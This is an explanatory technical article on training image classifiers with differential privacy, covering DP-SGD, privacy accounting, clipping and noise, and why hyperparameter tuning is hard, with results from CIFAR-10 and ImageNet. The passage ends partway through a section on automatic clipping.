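# Training Image Classifiers with Differential Privacy: Why Tuning Is Hard and How Hyperparameter Search Is Handled

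## What does differential privacy change about training an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a label to a picture, such as a breed of dog or a kind of tumour. It learns from a training set of labelled pictures, which can be sensitive, as hospital scans are. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the output of a computation can depend on any one record in its input. For a classifier, it limits how much anyone can learn about a single training picture from the finished model. Practitioners usually get this guarantee by changing the training algorithm, and the changes affect many of the settings they would otherwise carry over from earlier work.

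Two kinds of attack motivate training with differential privacy. In a membership inference attack, someone with access to the model tries to work out whether a particular picture was in the training set. This alone can do harm, because if every scan in the set came from a cancer patient, membership reveals the diagnosis. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker tries to recover the picture itself. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De, Berrada and colleagues, 2022) cites work in which powerful attackers rebuilt training images from a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. Membership is probably harder to hide, and it is what the definition of differential privacy addresses. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a survey and practical guide from Google, reports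 that even very weak privacy guarantees make reconstruction less effective. It suggests this is because the attacker has to recover a whole image from limited knowledge, whereas membership inference requires only a yes-or-no answer.

### The definition

Take a hospital with 50,000 chest scans, one per patient, and call this dataset D. Let D′ be the same dataset with one patient's scan removed. Training involves chance, so an algorithm A run on either dataset can produce many different models, some more probable than others. A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of datasets that differ in this way and every set S of possible outcomes,

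$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta ,$$

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped.

An outcome is a complete set of trained weights, the numbers that define the network. For example, S could be the set of all weights that make the network label this patient's scan correctly with more than 99% confidence. Suppose that training without the scan produces weights in S 1% of the time. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, training with the scan can produce them at most 2.7% of the time, so an attacker who sees a very confident prediction learns rather little. With ε = 8, the factor e^ε is about 2,981, and the inequality puts practically no limit on how often this happens.

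Ponomareva and colleagues call ε ≤ 1 strong and ε ≤ 10 reasonable for many applications, and say that above 10, ε alone is not enough evidence of anonymity. They concede that formal guarantees near ε = 10 can look dubious, but argue that the standard analysis assumes an attacker who sees every intermediate model, when usually only the last one is released. They expect better analysis to show that the true protection is stronger, though nobody has proved this for networks of this kind.

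The δ term allows for rare outcomes that break the e^ε limit. In the worst case, an algorithm could satisfy the definition and still expose each record with probability δ, so the usual advice is to keep δ well below 1/N, where N is the number of training examples. For 50,000 images, the common choice of 10⁻⁵ is only half of 1/N, which is not very cautious. With the Gaussian noise used in private training, however, the guarantee weakens gradually rather than failing catastrophically.

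Two values of ε are comparable only if they are based on the same definitions of a record and of neighbouring datasets. If a patient contributed 20 scans, a guarantee of ε = 2 per scan implies only a weaker guarantee of ε = 40 for the patient. Some papers define neighbouring datasets by replacing one record, and others by adding or removing one. For the same ε, the guarantee is roughly twice as strong under replacement.

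### One step of private training

Ordinary training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step the algorithm draws a batch of B images, computes how the error on them would change with each weight, and moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i \in \text{batch}} g_i .$$

Here w is the weights, g_i is the gradient of the error on image i, and η is the learning rate. This formula doesn't limit the influence of any one image, and an unusual scan can have a gradient hundreds of times longer than the others.

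Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, set out the private version that most later work uses, DP-SGD. One step goes like this:

1. Sample a batch. Each image enters independently with probability q = B/N, so the actual size of the batch varies around B.
2. Compute the gradient g_i of each image separately.
3. Clip. If g_i is longer than the clipping norm C, scale it down to length C. With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size, and a gradient of length 0.5 stays as it is.
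4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum, where σ is the noise multiplier.
6. Divide by B and update the weights.

In one line, with ξ standing for fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 in every coordinate:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i \in \text{batch}} \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right) g_i \;+\; \sigma C\,\xi\right).$$

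The privacy comes from the ratio of the noise to the largest change one image can make. Removing one image changes the gradient sum by at most C, and the noise in the direction of that change has standard deviation σC. With σ = 3, C = 1 and B = 4,096, one image can move the average gradient by at most 0.00024, while the noise in each coordinate of the average has a standard deviation of 0.00073.

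Differentially private training has to clip each image's gradient before summing the gradients. People also clip gradients in ordinary training, to keep it stable, but there they can clip the batch average. Clipping only the average would do little for privacy, because one image with an enormous gradient could still greatly change the result.

### From one step to a whole run

A training run repeats this step thousands of times on the same data. Two properties of differential privacy make it possible to bound the privacy loss of the whole run.

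The simpler one is post-processing. Once a computation satisfies the definition, nothing anyone does to its output can weaken the guarantee, as long as they do not go back to the data. The weights after each step depend on the data only through the noisy gradients, so protecting the gradients also protects the weights and every prediction made with them. Post-processing also allows some techniques without any further privacy loss, such as the running average of the weights that De and colleagues keep during training.

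The other property is composition, which means that the privacy losses from repeated uses of the same data add up in a known way. The simplest rule sums the ε's and the δ's, but over thousands of steps this gives a total too large to be useful. Abadi and colleagues introduced the moments accountant, which gives a much tighter bound. For q = 0.01, σ = 4, 10,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁵, it gives ε ≈ 1.26, while the best general composition theorem available for comparison gives 9.34.

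Part of the reduction in privacy loss comes from random sampling, because an image that had only a small chance of being in the batch is better hidden than one that was certainly there. According to *Rényi Differential Privacy of the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism* (Mironov, Talwar and Zhang, 2019), the privacy loss from a step scales with the square of the sampling rate q.

Their accountant, which De and colleagues also used, computes ε from σ, q and the number of steps T. It relies on a variant of the definition of differential privacy, which Mironov (2017) proposed in *Rényi Differential Privacy*. This variant measures how far apart the two output distributions are by their Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order α > 1 and gives more weight to rare, revealing outcomes as α grows.

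The calculation starts with a single step. Mironov and colleagues prove that, however many weights the network has, the worst case is no worse than a problem in one dimension: telling plain Gaussian noise from noise that, with probability q, someone has shifted by one unit. (The unit is C.) For whole-number α the cost of one step is then

$$\rho(\alpha) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\,\ln \sum_{k=0}^{\alpha} \binom{\alpha}{k}(1-q)^{\alpha-k}q^{k}\,e^{k(k-1)/(2\sigma^2)} .$$

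Costs of the same order simply add, so T steps cost Tρ(α). A conversion formula turns the total back into an ordinary guarantee,

$$\varepsilon = T\rho(\alpha) + \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\alpha-1},$$

and the accountant tries many values of α and keeps the smallest ε.

De and colleagues list N = 50,000, B = 4,096, σ = 3, T = 1,843 and δ = 10⁻⁵ for one of their CIFAR-10 runs. The sampling rate is 0.082, and an average image takes part in about 151 steps. At α = 5, which is close to the best order, each step adds 0.00203, for 3.74 over the whole run. Converting to ε adds 2.88, for a total of about 6.6. A tighter conversion formula, developed after this one, gives ε ≈ 6.0, the value in the paper. Doubling the number of steps would raise ε to about 8.9, less than the 12 that adding the ε values of two such runs would give.

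The privacy calculation does not include the learning rate, the clipping norm C, or the size of the network. C cancels out because the noise grows in proportion to it.

An ε computed by a privacy accountant is an upper bound, and different accountants can give different values for the same training run. Ponomareva and colleagues compare the Rényi method with a newer one that tracks the full distribution of the privacy loss. For a million examples, batches of 5,000 and σ = 1, the Rényi method gives ε = 1.2 after one epoch, while the newer method gives 0.59. After 100 epochs the two bounds are much closer, at 4.95 and 4.62.

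A more awkward problem with many published figures is that the formula assumes each image enters each batch independently at random, while most training software shuffles the dataset and works through it in order. De and colleagues say that theirs does too, although their privacy accounting assumes independent sampling. Ponomareva and colleagues call this practice common but inaccurate and trace it to the 2016 experiments. Shuffling may well protect about as much as independent sampling, but the best guarantees proved for it are weaker. The ε ≈ 6 above is therefore a proved bound for a slightly different procedure from the one that produced the model.

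Attacks on trained networks can test a privacy guarantee by putting a lower bound on the true ε. De and colleagues trained 500,000 small networks on a set of handwritten digits and another 500,000 on the same set plus one blank image, then used the error on the blank image to guess which networks had been trained on it. At a nominal ε of 8, with 60,000 training images, the attack's success showed only that the true ε was at least 2.15. With 100 training images, the lower bound rose to 4.33. Both results are consistent with the guarantee that ε is at most 8. The remaining gap could mean that the guarantee is loose or that a better attack exists, and the experiment doesn't show which.

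### Why batch normalisation has to go

The privacy proof for DP-SGD assumes that each image affects only its own gradient. Batch normalisation, a layer used in almost every image network until recently, violates this assumption. It rescales the signals inside the network by their mean and standard deviation over the current batch, so the network's computation for one image depends on all the others in the batch. Removing one image from a batch of 4,096 can therefore change every other gradient. Clipping still caps each gradient at C, but the total effect of removing the image can exceed C. The layer also stores running averages of these statistics for use after training, and the released model would include them without any added noise.

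Batch normalization can be adapted for private training. Ponomareva and colleagues describe computing its statistics on public images, or clipping them, adding noise, and including this extra use of the data in the privacy accounting. Most people replace the layer instead. Opacus, a widely used library for private training, does not run networks that contain it.

The usual replacement is group normalisation. At each layer, an image network represents a picture as a stack of channels, each a map of where some feature occurs. Group normalisation splits the channels of one image into groups (De and colleagues use 16) and rescales the values in each group using that group's mean and standard deviation. No information passes between images, so g_i again depends only on image i and the current weights. Some networks have shortcut connections, which carry a signal past a block of layers unchanged.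 In these networks, De and colleagues say it is crucial to put the normalisation inside the block and not on the shortcut, or very deep networks lose the benefit.

### Training from scratch and private fine-tuning

Results in this field come from two different settings that are easily confused. In training from scratch, the network starts from random weights and learns about images only through clipped and noisy gradients. In private fine-tuning, the network first learns from public data through ordinary training. DP-SGD then adapts it to the private images, changing either all the layers or only the last one, which turns features into labels. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, De and colleagues reach about 57% accuracy from scratch and about 95% after pre-training on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs.

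In fine-tuning, the privacy guarantee covers only the private images. If one of them, or a near copy, is also in the public set, the model has already been trained on it without any protection. This happened when De and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet after pre-training on an internal collection of 300 million images. For an early version of their paper, they mistakenly removed only the duplicates of ImageNet's validation images from that collection and left the duplicates of its training images. They then cleaned the collection and repeated the experiments. Calling images "public" is a judgement about consent as much as access, since images that anyone can download may still show people who would object to this use.

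### The settings to choose

The table compares the settings in ordinary training with those in DP-SGD. The last column shows whether a setting is used to calculate ε for a single run.

| Setting | Ordinary SGD | DP-SGD | Enters ε? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate η | yes | yes | no |
| Batch size B | yes | yes | yes, through q = B/N |
| Number of steps T, or epochs | yes, and easy to extend later | yes, limited by the budget | yes |
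| Weight decay λ (shrinks all weights slightly at each step) | yes | yes | no |
| Data augmentation (random crops, flips) | usually one altered copy per image | K copies, with their gradients averaged before clipping | no |
| Clipping norm C | optional, on the averaged gradient | required, on each image's gradient | no |
| Noise multiplier σ | none | yes | yes |

Usually ε and δ are fixed in advance as the privacy budget, so any two of σ, q and T determine the third. De and colleagues often choose σ and the batch size B, then use a privacy accountant to calculate how many steps the budget allows. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend fixing the batch size and the number of epochs first, then solving for σ. Either way, these choices have to be made before training. Training can stop early, but any step beyond the planned number exceeds the budget.

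This privacy accounting covers only one training run. De and colleagues tried many combinations of settings on the same data before choosing the ones they report, and they state that their ε does not include the privacy loss from that search.

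## Why do settings from ordinary training fail, and how much does tuning matter?

Most standard image networks have a published learning rate, batch size and training length that work, and practitioners usually start from those. These settings often fail badly with DP-SGD. *Toward Training at ImageNet Scale with Differential Privacy* (Kurakin, Song and colleagues, 2022) reports that ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 reached about 71% and 75% accuracy on ImageNet without privacy, but that simply swapping SGD for DP-SGD gave near-zero accuracy at any reasonable ε.

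De and colleagues attribute the difficulty to three differences between private and ordinary training. Clipping biases the average gradient, the added noise can be larger than the clipped gradient, and a fixed privacy budget makes σ, B and T depend on one another, so they have to be tuned together.

### Clipping can change the direction of a step

Suppose nine images in a batch of ten each have a gradient of 0.5 in the same direction, and the tenth has a gradient of 10 in the opposite direction. The average is −0.55, so the tenth image determines the direction of an ordinary step. With a clipping threshold of C = 1, the tenth gradient shrinks to 1, the average becomes +0.35, and the step reverses direction. This is an improvement if the tenth image is a mislabelled scan, but if it is the only example of a rare tumour, the network will learn that tumour slowly or not at all.

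Training with clipping but no noise gives a rough idea of how much clipping alone lowers accuracy. *Differentially Private Image Classification by Learning Priors from Random Processes* (Tang, Panda and colleagues, 2023) lists 88.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for De and colleagues' method without noise. Networks of the same design get more than 94% in ordinary training, though some of that gap may come from the loss of batch normalisation and other differences. With noise, accuracy drops to 79.5% at ε = 8 and 56.8% at ε = 1. So in these experiments, the noise and the limit on steps together lower accuracy more than clipping does.

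### The noise is longer than the gradient

The network behind those figures is WRN-16-4, a 16-layer member of the Wide-ResNet family that many papers on private training use. It has 2,752,506 weights, according to Klause, Ziller and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially private training of residual networks with scale normalisation*. With noise of standard deviation σ/B (in units of C) on each of p weights, the whole noise vector has a length of about

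$$\frac{\sigma\sqrt{p}}{B} = \frac{3 \times 1{,}659}{4{,}096} \approx 1.2$$

for σ = 3 and B = 4,096. The average clipped gradient has a length of at most 1 in the same units. It gets there only if every image has a gradient at least as long as C and all of them point the same way, which doesn't happen in practice. So the noise is longer than the signal at every step. At ε = 1, where De and colleagues used σ = 10 with the same batch size, the noise vector has a length of about 4.

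The formula gives a noise length of 1.01 for WRN-16-4 at σ = 2.49 and B = 4,096, which matches the value measured in *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale* (Shanmugam, Barnes and Taylor, 2026).

A network can still learn this way because the noise's length comes from tiny amounts in 2.75 million directions. Along any single direction chosen in advance, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.00073. If the average clipped gradient has a length of 0.3, it is about 400 times as large as the noise in its own direction, and nearly all of the noise moves the weights at right angles to it.

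Sideways movement does harm only where the error curves upwards. Set C = 1, and write g for the true gradient, ḡ for the average clipped gradient and H for the matrix of second derivatives of the error, which describes its curvature. To second order, one step changes the error on average by

$$-\eta\, g\cdot\bar g \;+\; \frac{\eta^2}{2}\left(\bar g^{\top} H \bar g + \frac{\sigma^2}{B^2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H\right).$$

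The first term is the progress, which is proportional to η. The noise appears only in the last term, which is proportional to η² and to tr H, the sum of the curvatures over all directions. If most directions are nearly flat, noise in them raises the loss only slightly. As long as ḡ still has a positive inner product with g after clipping, a small enough learning rate reduces the loss on average, however long the noise vector is.

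Training with small steps takes many of them. Over several steps the gradients add up, while the noise partly cancels. If the gradient kept its length of 0.3 and its direction, the summed gradient and the summed noise would each have a length of about 4.8 after 16 steps. After 100 steps, the summed gradient would have a length of 30 and the noise 12. Real gradients change direction as the weights move, so this is optimistic, but it shows why private training benefits from more steps, even though the privacy budget limits how many it can take.

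The √p in the formula led many researchers to expect large networks to do badly under DP-SGD. Kurakin and colleagues found some support for this on ImageNet. At ε = 13.2, ResNet-18 reached 6.9% accuracy and the larger ResNet-50 only 5.0%, while at an ε of a billion, where the noise is negligible, ResNet-50 led by 58.8% to 55.4%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, De and colleagues found that the best network depth depended on data augmentation. Without it, a 16-layer network beat all the deeper ones, but when they averaged the gradients of 16 altered copies of each image, the 40-layer network clearly won.

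### A fixed budget ties the settings together

Under a fixed privacy budget, a longer run needs more noise at every step. De and colleagues' best WRN-16-4 run at ε = 8 used σ = 3, B = 4,096 and 2,468 steps. Doubling the steps at the same ε and batch size would require a σ of about 4.2. The length of the noise vector would grow from 1.2 to 1.7, and a learning rate that suited the old noise might be too high.

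Changing the batch size also changes the noise multiplier required. At ε = 4, Shanmugam and colleagues' values for σ rise from 0.88 at a batch size of 256 to 2.49 at 4,096, because each image takes part in more of the steps. Someone who increases the batch size without raising σ therefore exceeds the privacy budget. The noise length still falls, from 5.71 to 1.01, because the algorithm divides the noise by a batch 16 times as large. Keeping the batch of 256 that worked without privacy therefore makes the noise more than five times as long as it would be with a batch of 4,096.

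The best settings also change with the privacy budget. When De and colleagues tightened ε from 8 to 1 for the same network and batch size, the best noise multiplier σ rose from 3 to 10, the number of steps T fell from 2,468 to 875, and the learning rate η fell from 4 to 2. Trying five values each of the batch size B, T and η gives 125 combinations, and the privacy budget determines σ for each one.

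### What the changes are worth on CIFAR-10

De and colleagues measured how much a better training recipe improves accuracy. They started from a 40-layer Wide-ResNet with its batch normalisation removed, a batch size of 256 and no data augmentation, then added changes one at a time at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. They trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and kept 5,000 for validation. They report the median accuracy of five runs.

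| Training recipe | Validation accuracy | Gain | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no normalisation | 50.8% | | 51.2% |
| + group normalisation | 66.3% | 15.5 | 67.9% |
| + batch size 4,096 | 70.0% | 3.7 | 73.4% |
| + weight standardisation | 71.2% | 1.2 | 74.7% |
| + 16 altered copies per image (K = 16) | 78.4% | 7.2 | 79.4% |
| + running average of the weights | 79.7% | 1.3 | 81.5% |

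The largest gain comes mostly from fixing the problems caused by having no normalisation. Without it, a 40-layer network is hard to train because signals can grow or fade from layer to layer. Group normalisation keeps them at a steady size. Weight standardisation does something similar to the weights, adjusting those that feed each output channel to have a mean of zero and a fixed spread. The larger batch makes the noise smaller relative to the gradient.

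Practitioners normally crop or flip each image at random every time the network sees it. With DP-SGD, this lowered both training and validation accuracy, which De and colleagues attributed to extra variation in the gradients. They instead used 16 altered copies of each image, averaged the copies' gradients, and clipped the average, so one image could change the sum by at most C. Clipping each copy's gradient separately would have increased the privacy loss, because one image could then change the sum by up to 16C. Keeping a running average of the weights evens out the step-to-step oscillations that noise causes. It also reduced the standard deviation between runs from 0.9 points to 0.2.

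Training and validation accuracy stay within a few points of each other throughout. The network hardly overfits, but it has difficulty fitting the training images. This is why methods for preventing overfitting, such as dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training), tend to make private training worse, and De and colleagues removed them.

They also retuned the learning rate and the noise multiplier for every row, and the privacy budget then determined the number of steps. That makes the comparison fair, but it means the table does not isolate the value of tuning, since no row uses the full recipe with a learning rate copied from ordinary training. The 28.9-point difference between the first and last rows comes from both better techniques and a search at each stage, and the individual gains would probably differ if the techniques were added in another order.

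### Comparing the same algorithm across laboratories

Comparing baselines from different groups gives another, cruder measure of how much tuning matters. Papers that propose a new method usually run plain DP-SGD for comparison, and their results for it vary a great deal. Hudişteanu, Kalinin and Cyffers (2025), in *DP-MicroAdam*, trained WRN-16-4 on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD and got 62.0% accuracy at ε = 4 and 71.0% at ε = 8. De and colleagues got 71.9% and 79.5% with the same network design and privacy budgets. The two groups' DP-SGD results therefore differ by 8 to 10 points, while the new optimiser in *DP-MicroAdam* improves on that paper's own baseline by 0.2 and 0.4 points.

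Small gains over a weak baseline can still be useful if they take little tuning. Hudişteanu and colleagues ran their optimiser at standard default settings, and matching DP-SGD without a search is useful. Shanmugam and colleagues make a larger claim, a 20.9% improvement over DP-SGD on one large network, for a method that denoises the gradient after the noise is added. But their best CIFAR-10 accuracy at ε = 4 in any configuration is 50.3%, more than 20 points below what De and colleagues get from plain DP-SGD. The method may well help, but these results don't show whether it would improve a well-tuned recipe.

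Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, write that the field has no consensus on which techniques are most effective or whether they perform as claimed. They add that differences in code, data and network design make direct comparison hard.

### ImageNet from scratch

ImageNet has 25 times as many training images as CIFAR-10 and 100 times as many classes, and private training from scratch was close to useless on it until 2022. Kurakin and colleagues trained ResNet-18 for ten epochs with batches of 1,024, trying six learning rates between 1 and 40, and the best run reached 6.9% accuracy at ε = 13.2. A few months later, De and colleagues reached 32.4% at ε = 8.

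Tuning surely explains some of this jump, but De and colleagues ran only a very limited search on ImageNet because each trial took so much computation. They relied mainly on the CIFAR-10 recipe and far more computation. Their run took 71,589 steps with batches of 16,384, or about 920 epochs, with four altered copies of each image. Nobody would train for that long without privacy, and a search limited to ordinary training lengths would never have found this setting.

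In 2023, Sander and colleagues raised the figure to 39.2% at ε = 8, finding their settings with trials that took much less compute. More recent work has not clearly passed it. *DiSK* (2024) describes an optimiser that filters noise out of the sequence of gradients and reports 36.89% as a new record, but it compares this with De and colleagues' result and overlooks the 39.2%. Hudişteanu and colleagues reached 38.1% in 2025 and acknowledge the higher figure. ResNet-50 gets about 75% without privacy.

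### The best accuracies, with and without other images

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 when training from scratch has improved even less. De and colleagues reached a best test accuracy of 81.4% at ε = 8, using a 40-layer network with K = 32 and batches of 16,384. The previous best at a similar privacy budget was 71.7%. Klause and colleagues added a further normalisation step to the 16-layer version and got 82.5%. At ε = 1, De and colleagues reached 56.8%, below the 60.3% that Tramèr and Boneh got with hand-designed image features and a much simpler classifier.

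A larger improvement came from changing the starting point. Tang and colleagues first trained the network, without using any of the privacy budget, on images that an untrained image generator produced from random numbers. These images contain shapes and textures but no photographed objects. For private training, they kept De and colleagues' settings, except that they first used a small part of the budget to train the last layer. In an early test, this kind of warm start added 2.7 points without noise and 12.5 points with the noise of ε = 1. Someone who tested the idea only in ordinary training might have rejected it because the gain was so small.

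Pre-training on real photographs helps far more. The table gives the leading figures for each kind of extra data. JFT-4B is an internal Google collection of four billion labelled images.

| Private dataset | Extra training data | Source | ε | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | Klause and colleagues | 8 | 82.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | randomly generated images | Tang and colleagues | 1 | 72.3% |
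| CIFAR-10 | randomly generated images | Tang and colleagues | 4 | 81.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | De and colleagues | 8 | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Hudişteanu and colleagues | 8 | 97.1% |
| ImageNet | none | Sander and colleagues | 8 | 39.2% |
| ImageNet | JFT-4B | De and colleagues | 1 | 84.4% |
| ImageNet | JFT-4B | De and colleagues | 8 | 86.7% |

When good public data is available, tuning can add little accuracy. The network that reached 97.1% on CIFAR-10 with privacy reaches 98.5% without it, and the one that reached 86.7% on ImageNet reaches 88.5%. So tuning matters most, in points of accuracy, for people without suitable public images.

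### Figures that cannot be compared

Two rows in a table like this are comparable only if their models used the same extra data. In *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2025) argue that papers have used such different public datasets that it is hard to tell which techniques work. They propose separate categories for no public data, ImageNet, LAION-2B (two billion captioned web images), and any public data. They also ask researchers to name their privacy accountant, since a tighter one can give a lower bound on privacy loss for the same training run.

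Their public leaderboard follows these categories, but it doesn't include all the record results. Its top entries without public data are still De and colleagues' 81.4% on CIFAR-10 and 32.4% on ImageNet. It also lists accuracy at ε = 0, from networks trained without the private images. A network trained on LAION-2B reaches 80.1% on ImageNet this way. Some well-known private results at ε = 8 are only a few points higher, so most of their accuracy must come from the public data.

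Results also differ in what the guarantee covers, which is harder to spot. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, July 2026) reports 82.96% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 and 88.17% at ε = 4, training from scratch. Without photographs, the best figures in the table at those budgets are 72.3% and 81.9%. But the paper's method protects only the images and treats the labels as public, whereas DP-SGD protects both. It randomises the class probabilities that the network outputs during training, while DP-SGD adds noise to the gradients. In a hospital dataset the label may be the diagnosis, which many patients would most want to hide. (Other researchers protect only the labels, which also gives much better accuracy than DP-SGD.) The like-for-like comparison for the 88.17% is with Monir and Ghinita (2024), who also left the labels public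 and got 78.37% at the same ε.

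## How does the clipping norm interact with the learning rate?

Changing the clipping norm C does not change ε, but it affects accuracy in two ways. A small C distorts the gradient, and in the usual form of the algorithm, C also affects the length of every step, which the learning rate is supposed to control. Much of the conflicting advice about C comes from confusing these two effects.

### Bias and variance with four gradients

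Suppose a batch contains four images. Three of them have gradients that point the same way, call it east, with lengths 0.5, 1 and 2. The network gets the fourth image badly wrong, and its gradient points north with length 8. The true sum is 3.5 east and 8 north. With σ = 1, DP-SGD produces the following:

| C | Clipped sum (east, north) | Length of sum | Noise in each direction (σC) | Length ÷ noise | Sum ÷ C |
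|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | (3.5, 8) | 8.73 | 16 | 0.55 | (0.22, 0.5) |
| 8 | (3.5, 8) | 8.73 | 8 | 1.09 | (0.44, 1) |
| 2 | (3.5, 2) | 4.03 | 2 | 2.02 | (1.75, 1) |
| 1 | (2.5, 1) | 2.69 | 1 | 2.69 | (2.5, 1) |
| 0.5 | (1.5, 0.5) | 1.58 | 0.5 | 3.16 | (3, 1) |
| 0.1 | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.32 | 0.1 | 3.16 | (3, 1) |

At C = 16 the algorithm clips nothing, so the sum is unbiased, but its variance is high because the noise in each direction is almost twice the length of the whole gradient. Lowering C to 1 makes the noise 16 times smaller and the signal only about three times smaller, but it introduces bias. The clipped sum points 22° north of east instead of 66°, because the algorithm cuts the fourth gradient to an eighth of its length.

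At C = 0.5, the length of the shortest gradient, all four gradients end up equally long. Reducing C further shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor, so the signal's direction and the ratio between the two stay the same. De and colleagues point out that bias and variance both level off as C approaches zero. In earlier experiments, many small values of C had worked about equally well, which they take as a hint that reducing the noise matters more than avoiding the bias.

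Training for more steps averages out noise but not bias. Vatan Khah, Chezhegov and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Clipped-SGD*, prove that with a fixed clipping norm C, the weights converge to a neighbourhood of the best solution, and that the size of this neighbourhood can be balanced against the privacy noise. Earlier proofs of this kind typically needed C to grow with the number of steps, which doesn't suit private training.

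### Why a smaller C needs a larger learning rate

If C is smaller than every gradient in the batch, the clipping factor is C/‖g_i‖ for every image, and C moves outside the brackets of the standard update:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta\, C}{B}\left(\sum_{i \in \text{batch}} \frac{g_i}{\lVert g_i\rVert} + \sigma\,\xi\right).$$

When every per-image gradient is longer than the clipping norm C, only the product of C and the learning rate η matters. Training with η = 2 and C = 0.5 is then the same as training with η = 10 and C = 0.1. Someone who tries several small values of C at a fixed η therefore compares step lengths and learns almost nothing about clipping. If some gradients are shorter than C, the equivalence is only approximate, because C also affects which gradients the algorithm clips. If all of them are shorter, raising C only adds noise.

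This can make accuracy look more sensitive to C than it is. In *Automatic Clipping*, Bu, Wang and colleagues (2022) cite a ResNet-18 on ImageNet whose accuracy falls from 45% to 31% when C doubles, and to 0.1% when it quadruples. The example comes from Kurakin and colleagues' experiments, and the 45% matches their result at an ε of about ten million, where there is little noise. Bu and colleagues note similar drops with no noise. Without noise, a larger C only reduces clipping and lengthens the steps, so the most likely explanation is that the steps became too long. A smaller η would probably have prevented the drop.

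De and colleagues separate the two settings by dividing the clipped gradient by C:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_{i \in \text{batch}} \min\!\left(\frac{1}{C}, \frac{1}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right) g_i + \sigma\,\xi\right).$$

Each image now contributes a vector of length at most 1, and the noise no longer depends on C. The privacy guarantee stays the same, because dividing by a known constant after clipping only rescales the result. The last column of the table shows the effect on the four gradients. For small C the sum settles at (3, 1), so a learning rate that works for C = 0.5 also works for C = 0.1. For both forms to give the same training, η in the divided update must be C times η in the standard one, and if weight decay is used, λ must be divided by C.

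De and colleagues trained WRN-16-4 over a grid of clipping norms (C) and learning rates (η), with a batch size of 4,096 and 16 altered copies of each image. The best η didn't change with C as long as C was at most 1, and accuracy became less sensitive to C. They therefore fixed C = 1 for every experiment in the paper and searched only over η. Several later groups also use C = 1 throughout.

Papers write the update differently, so a learning rate from one needs converting before it is reused in another. De and colleagues' η = 4 becomes 40 in the standard update if C is 0.1. Bu and colleagues don't divide the update by the batch size, so at B = 4,096 and C = 1, the same η = 4 becomes roughly 0.001 in their version.

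With optimisers such as Adam and AdaGrad, C can cancel out of the update. These optimisers divide each step by a running measure of recent gradient sizes, so if every private gradient is multiplied by C, the measure is too, and the two factors cancel. Bu and colleagues prove this for a version of DP-SGD that scales every gradient to the same length. Ordinary clipping comes close to that version when C is small, so with Adam, lowering an already small C hardly changes the update, and η can stay the same.

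### Tuning C and η in turn

Kurakin and colleagues kept the standard update and searched over C and η together, in ten-epoch runs of ResNet-18 on ImageNet. Without noise, accuracy was highest at every C above 10, where clipping had effectively stopped. With noise, the best C was always below 10, and η times C was constant across the best combinations, as the algebra predicts. Extremely small values of C with extremely large learning rates gave lower accuracy and less stable training. The algebra doesn't predict this, so it must have another cause, possibly their weight decay, whose effect also grows with η.

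From these runs they drew up a procedure that replaces most of the two-dimensional search with two one-dimensional ones:

1. Find a good learning rate without privacy, for example on a public dataset.
2. Keep that learning rate, set σ = 0, and try different values of C. Choose the smallest C at which accuracy stays close to the accuracy without clipping.
3. Fix that C, set σ from the privacy budget, and search over η again.
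4. If there is compute left, try a small grid around the values found.

With six values for each setting, steps 2 and 3 take 12 runs, compared with 36 for the full grid. However, step 2 may stop at a larger C than necessary, because lowering C at a fixed η also makes each update smaller, and accuracy may fall for that reason before the bias does much harm.

Kurakin and colleagues say the procedure is not private. If the trials use the private images, each image affects the final choice of C and η, and step 2 trains on those images without noise. They leave a private version to future work.

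### Removing C or letting it adapt

Bu and colleagues argue that there is no need to choose the clipping norm C. They noticed that the best published results often came from very small values, such as 0.1 for language models and 1 for ImageNet. In one set of experiments with GPT-2, they found that DP-SGD had clipped every gradient at every step. When DP-SGD clips every gradient, it might as well scale them all to length 1.

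Doing exactly that causes a problem when gradients disagree. Suppose one image has a gradient of 3 to the right and another a gradient of 1 to the left. The true sum is 2 to the right, but after scaling they cancel and the weights stop moving. Bu and colleagues call this a lazy region, and ordinary clipping has it too whenever C is below both lengths. Their remedy, automatic clipping, adds a small constant γ to the denominator:

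$$\hat g_i = \frac{g_i}{\lVert g_i\rVert + \gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 0.01 .$$

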